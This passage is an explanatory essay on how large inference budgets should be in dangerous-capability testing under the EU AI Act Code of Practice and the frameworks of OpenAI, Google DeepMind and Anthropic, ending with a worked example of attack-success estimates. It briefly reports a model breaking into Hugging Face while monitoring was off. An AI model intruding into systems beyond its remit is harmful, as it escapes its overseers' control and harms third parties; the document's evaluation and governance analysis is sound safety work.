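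This doesn't prove the projections wrong. If both models really could carry out a catastrophic attack for $10 million, the older one should have had better safeguards too. But the projections for weak models are the least reliable, because they extrapolate furthest beyond the measured budgets. A developer that had to restrict every model on such evidence would soon ignore it.

When deciding whether to release a model, it helps to compare it with what attackers can already get at the same budget. If the older model is public, the new one raises a state's chance of success from 84% to 98%, and that of someone with $23 from 5% to 35%. The second increase is larger, and testers can measure it directly instead of projecting it. A developer that looked only at the state's budget would miss it.

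## The EU Code of Practice and the developers' own frameworks

In the European Union, the choice of a test budget is also a legal matter. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as a sophisticated attack on critical infrastructure. One way to comply is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers dangerous-capability evaluations.

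### The Code's legal status

Developers must comply with the Act, but signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission has confirmed that developers can use it to demonstrate compliance. A developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had tested too little.

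The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, gives the timetable in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to a model or order a recall began only on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the chapter could also shape norms outside Europe.

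### Where inference compute appears in the Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) first mentions inference compute in recital (b), an introductory clause that guides how the rules are read. Under this recital, developers should take into account "the computing resources available at inference time" and the software around the model, as far as both are reasonably foreseeable. A developer can foresee that a customer will pay for 50 million tokens or that a state might spend $10 million, but nobody can foresee an attacker who tries every setting of the thirty-dial lock.

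Measure 1.2 covers the quick tests that developers run between full assessments. Developers choose when to run these tests and justify their choice. The suggested triggers include elapsed time, training compute, user access and inference compute. For example, a developer could retest a model whenever its product allows ten times as many tokens per task. But these triggers are only examples, so another developer could retest every three months and ignore inference compute.

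Inference compute also affects when a developer must repeat the full assessment. Before releasing a model, the developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if the model's capabilities change enough to undermine the case that its risk is acceptable, and the measure lists increased inference compute as one cause of such a change. If the change is deliberate and will reach customers, the developer must finish the new assessment before it does.

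This bears on the February 2026 upgrade to Gemini's Deep Think mode, which Google released without publishing safety results. If the upgrade was a material change to an existing model, the Code required a new assessment before release. If it was a new model, as Mowshowitz believed, it needed its own Model Report. That report could have been up to 15 business days late if Google had sent an interim version and the AI Office had accepted that Google was acting in good faith.

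The full report goes to the AI Office, so the missing publication doesn't show that Google broke the Code. Developers have to publish a summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Code gives the public no general right to the documentation Calvin wanted.

### A realistic attacker and no stated budget

Appendix 3.2 bears most directly on how large a test budget should be. Developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating the model, for example by "adapting test-time compute" (inference compute). At a minimum, they must match the elicitation ability of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario and the way people are expected to use the model, including the tools and software around it.

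A developer may therefore need to test at more than one budget. If most customers spend $5 on a task but the scenario involves a criminal group with $50,000, a test at $5 covers the expected use but not the attacker. A company that sells a mode with 64 cooperating agents also has to test that mode, even if it thinks few criminals could have built one themselves.

Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as measuring the abilities that "can likely be attained", which excludes an attack that no one could pay for. Another recital requires the effort to be proportionate to the risk. Both provisions limit the instruction to minimise underestimation, which alone might seem to call for ever larger budgets.

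Under Appendix 3.4, testers need enough computation for sufficiently long, parallel and repeated runs, as well as engineers who can fix the bugs and refusals that lower a model's score. The appendix gives no figure for computation, but it suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In those four weeks, a tester could complete about 15 consecutive runs as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, with no time left for preparation or analysis. Testers could fit in more runs by doing them in parallel, but an agent that works for a year still could not finish in time.

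The Code does specify a budget for one kind of attacker. Developers have to protect their models from theft by "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This definition applies to securing the model's weights, and nothing in Appendix 3.2 extends it to elicitation. An evaluator could still use it as an upper limit for a capable criminal group. This limit would be generous, because ten people working for three months at the $200 an hour assumed earlier would cost about $960,000, leaving little for tokens. Criminals who work for a share of the ransom would have more to spend on computation.

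Measure 4.1 of the Code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation and for improvements in capability after the test, but the Code doesn't set its size. Developers must also list the foreseeable conditions under which their conclusion would no longer hold. A fall in the price of an attack is an obvious candidate, and would prompt a review just as the review date does for an infeasible attack on a cipher.

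A developer can skip independent external testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and have no known differences that would make it more dangerous. This exemption could undermine the rules if developers apply it carelessly. AISI found that low token limits understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, so two models might look equal at 2.5 million tokens and differ greatly at 50 million. A developer using the exemption should therefore compare the models at large token budgets too.

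### The Code's own reliance on infeasible search

Appendix 4.2 requires developers to encrypt unreleased model weights with at least 256-bit security, as appropriate, when storing or moving them. Trying every 256-bit key at a trillion keys a second would take about 4 × 10<sup>57</sup> years, so Samwald and colleagues can treat the encryption as protection.

Developers also have to guard against shortcuts by keeping the keys on a tamper-resistant chip, limiting who can use the decrypted weights and checking the surrounding software for flaws. So although the Code requires realistic elicitation, it accepts that some attacks need too much computation to matter, and it requires separate protection against easier attacks.

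### What the companies' frameworks add

Signatories must write their own frameworks for deciding when a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates the Code and goes beyond what the law requires. OpenAI applied the April 2025 version when it placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, the company had announced a rewrite because, Constantin reports, it thought the framework no longer fit the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new procedures, including safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and a review before each stage of a model's use. It is unclear how these procedures relate to the promised rewrite.

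The April 2025 version requires testers to use the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a variant that almost never refuses, in order to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Testers should also consider what access attackers will have, so they should fine-tune a model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. These requirements cover inference compute only implicitly, since the most capable setting usually uses the most tokens. But an attacker with $1 million could go beyond a product's highest setting by running it thousands of times and keeping whatever works.

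OpenAI's framework treats cost inconsistently. OpenAI tracks a type of harm only if AI makes possible something that existing tools could not do at the same scale, for the same actor or at the same cost. Yet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity does not mention cost. Read literally, the threshold covers a model that breaks into many well-defended systems without human help, whether each success costs $100 or $100 million.

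In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of how it complies with the EU Code and a similar California law. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The newer document is more specific about one attacker, because a model reaches its second cybersecurity tier by giving "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Success on a state's budget would be weak evidence that a model had reached that tier. The third tier, like the Critical threshold, specifies neither an actor nor a price.

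As an example of its safety margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This rule makes the test budget more important, since a weak test rules out very little. The rule also works only if the company suspects a problem. Monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

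Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) has early-warning levels that act as a safety margin by prompting further work before a model reaches the capability threshold itself. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version raised the security standard for models that could be misused, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The commentary criticises the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgment, with little external accountability. Google's rule about retesting after a "material" improvement has the same weakness.

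Versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2025 similarly instructed testers to consider the resources a realistic attacker would have, including scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They also called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that accounts for better methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. The compute trigger would miss a model that became more capable only because its users used more compute on each task, though the six-month trigger would eventually catch it.

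### Do the frameworks ignore inference compute?

The evidence supports only part of Noam Brown's criticism that developers' frameworks overlook large inference budgets. METR found provisions on elicitation in seven of the twelve company policies it compared, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It found none in the policies of Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

Companies have also varied inference compute in their tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practice with Appendix 3.2. It notes that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and reported pass@5 for some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google also compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think.

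Brown's criticism is more convincing about what companies commit to and disclose. OpenAI's rule about using the highest settings doesn't specify a budget, and Google's model card gave none for its Deep Think tests. Five attempts are also little evidence of what an attacker could do with 10,000. A company can mention elicitation in its framework and test its strongest product mode without outsiders learning which attackers the result covers.

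### Why training-compute thresholds become less accurate

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so needs this scrutiny, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate other models. A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate training compute before release, and it doesn't depend on what customers do later.

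A model's performance depends on both training and inference compute. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, estimates that a model with a tenth of another's training compute would need about 25 (10<sup>1.4</sup>) times as much inference compute to match it.

A smaller gap is enough to make the legal threshold misleading. Suppose that model A took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and model B took 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The Act presumes that A poses systemic risk and makes no such presumption about B. The training gap is fourfold, so B needs

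4<sup>1.4</sup> ≈ 7

times as much inference compute. If A can carry out an attack for $100 of computation, B can do it for about $700. Many attackers could afford either, but only A would automatically receive the full assessment.

MIRI's exchange rate can't be applied to every task or over every range. On HealthBench, increasing the inference budget more than 600-fold added almost nothing, so extra tokens could hardly have replaced further training. Gemini 3 Pro would have needed a 200-million-fold increase in its inference budget to match the upgraded Deep Think. At MIRI's rate, that corresponds to an almost millionfold increase in training compute within three months, which is implausible. The new model probably also benefited from better training methods and data, which don't count as training compute.

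The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that the consequences depend on how developers use extra inference compute. If they use it to run a finished model, the model's abilities can grow after the regulator has classified it, and training-compute thresholds become less useful. The strongest performance would then be expensive, which would limit how many people could use it. If developers instead use inference compute to produce training material for the next model, the improvement can become part of that model and be cheap for everyone who runs it. The falling cost of solving ARC-AGI tasks suggests that regulators should not rely on high costs to limit access for long.

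In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs of the groups that wrote the chapter doubted that 10<sup>25</sup> operations would remain a suitable threshold. Replacing it with a limit on inference compute would be difficult, because the same model may answer a question for one customer and work for three days for another. It makes more sense to keep training compute as a first filter and retest models when the inference budgets available to users rise, as Measure 1.2 permits. The Commission could then designate a model below the threshold if it showed dangerous capabilities at an affordable budget.

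### Declaring the budget

A regulator can't judge whether a test matched a realistic attacker without knowing how much the tester spent. The Code comes close to requiring this information. Developers must explain in the Model Report how they elicited the model's abilities and how its scores compared across test settings. They must also supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. But the Code doesn't explicitly require them to report a token limit or a cost, and many published results leave these out.

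Under a proposal at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, developers would declare their inference budgets and test at several of them. A useful declaration would give the limit for each run, the number of runs, how much of the budget the model used, the price per token on the day of the test, and whether the runs were independent or built on each other. Testers record most of this anyway, so declaring it would take very little extra work.

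Testing at several budgets costs more than testing at one. Suppose a tester makes five runs at each of 71 tasks, as AISI did, and repeats this with limits of $10, $100 and $1,000 per run. If every run used its full budget, the three sets would cost $3,550, $35,500 and $355,000. The tester could skip the two cheaper sets by recording how much each $1,000 run had spent when it first succeeded, but that would save only about a tenth of the total. A model may also work differently when it is told it has $1,000 to spend rather than $10, so the tester would still need some runs with the lower limits.

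Starting with the cheap runs would save much more. If 20 tasks remained unsolved at $100, the tester could run only those at $1,000, which would cost $100,000 instead of $355,000. The tasks solved for $100 are already within reach of almost any attacker, and knowing how much more reliably the model solves them at $1,000 would rarely affect the decision about safeguards.

Publishing the exact price of a successful attack could help criminals decide whether to attempt it. The Code allows developers to remove dangerous details from the public summary and send the full version to the AI Office. A public range, such as "between $10,000 and $100,000", would let outsiders see which attackers the test covered without revealing the cheapest method. The Code also allows small developers to report in less detail, so they could start with the declaration alone.

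### One model, two attackers

An invented example shows how an evaluator might choose a budget under the Code. A developer has a new model that can attack company networks. The evaluator considers two scenarios, a small criminal group trying to shut down a hospital for ransom and a state trying to disable a power grid. The developer has decided that either risk is unacceptable without added safeguards if the attacker has at least a 50% chance of success.

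The evaluator must first estimate what each attacker could spend on computation, since the Code doesn't give a figure. Suppose the criminal group has $50,000. Developers must normally update the Model Report for their most capable models every six months, and if costs fell tenfold a year, an attack would become about three times cheaper in that time. The evaluator therefore applies a threefold safety margin, which gives $150,000. The price of a single model usually falls much more slowly than tenfold a year, so most of the margin covers better tools and anything the testers missed. For the state, the evaluator uses Brown's figure of $10 million, before any margin.

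Suppose each run costs $5,000, and two of 100 runs succeed on a practice network that resembles both targets. The test costs $500,000, far more than the criminals could spend. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is as follows.

| Attacker | Budget | Runs | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | $50,000 | 10 | 18% | 2% to 52% |
| Criminal group with safety margin | $150,000 | 30 | 45% | 7% to 89% |
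| State | $10 million | 2,000 | nearly 100% | 99% to nearly 100% |

The best estimate for the criminal group is below 50% even with the safety margin, but the test can't rule out a much higher figure. OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out, so a developer following this practice would add safeguards. To rule out a crossing at the $150,000 budget with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need about 130 runs with no successes, which would cost $650,000.

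The state's result looks more certain, but it depends entirely on the assumption of independence, which fails if the power grid is protected against the few attacks the model knows. The evaluator should test more networks and let some runs continue for much longer. Ruling out a 50% chance of success for the state would be impractical in any case, because it would take about 8,600 failures in a row and cost $43 million.

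The Code doesn't specify whether a developer that can't afford this may project the results instead. It is probably best read as allowing projection, provided the developer treats the gap between the tested budget and the state's budget as possible under-elicitation and widens the safety margin to account for it. The developer would also have to describe the projection and its uncertainty in the Model Report, so that the AI Office could challenge them.

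The Code's definition of cyber risk includes greatly increasing the impact of attacks as well as making them easier for weaker actors. A state that already has skilled hackers therefore belongs in the assessment if the model would let it attack many more targets. Measure 2.2 requires only "appropriate" scenarios, so the developer could try to avoid the problem by leaving the state out. It would spend less on testing and get fewer alarming results if it considered only attackers with little money.
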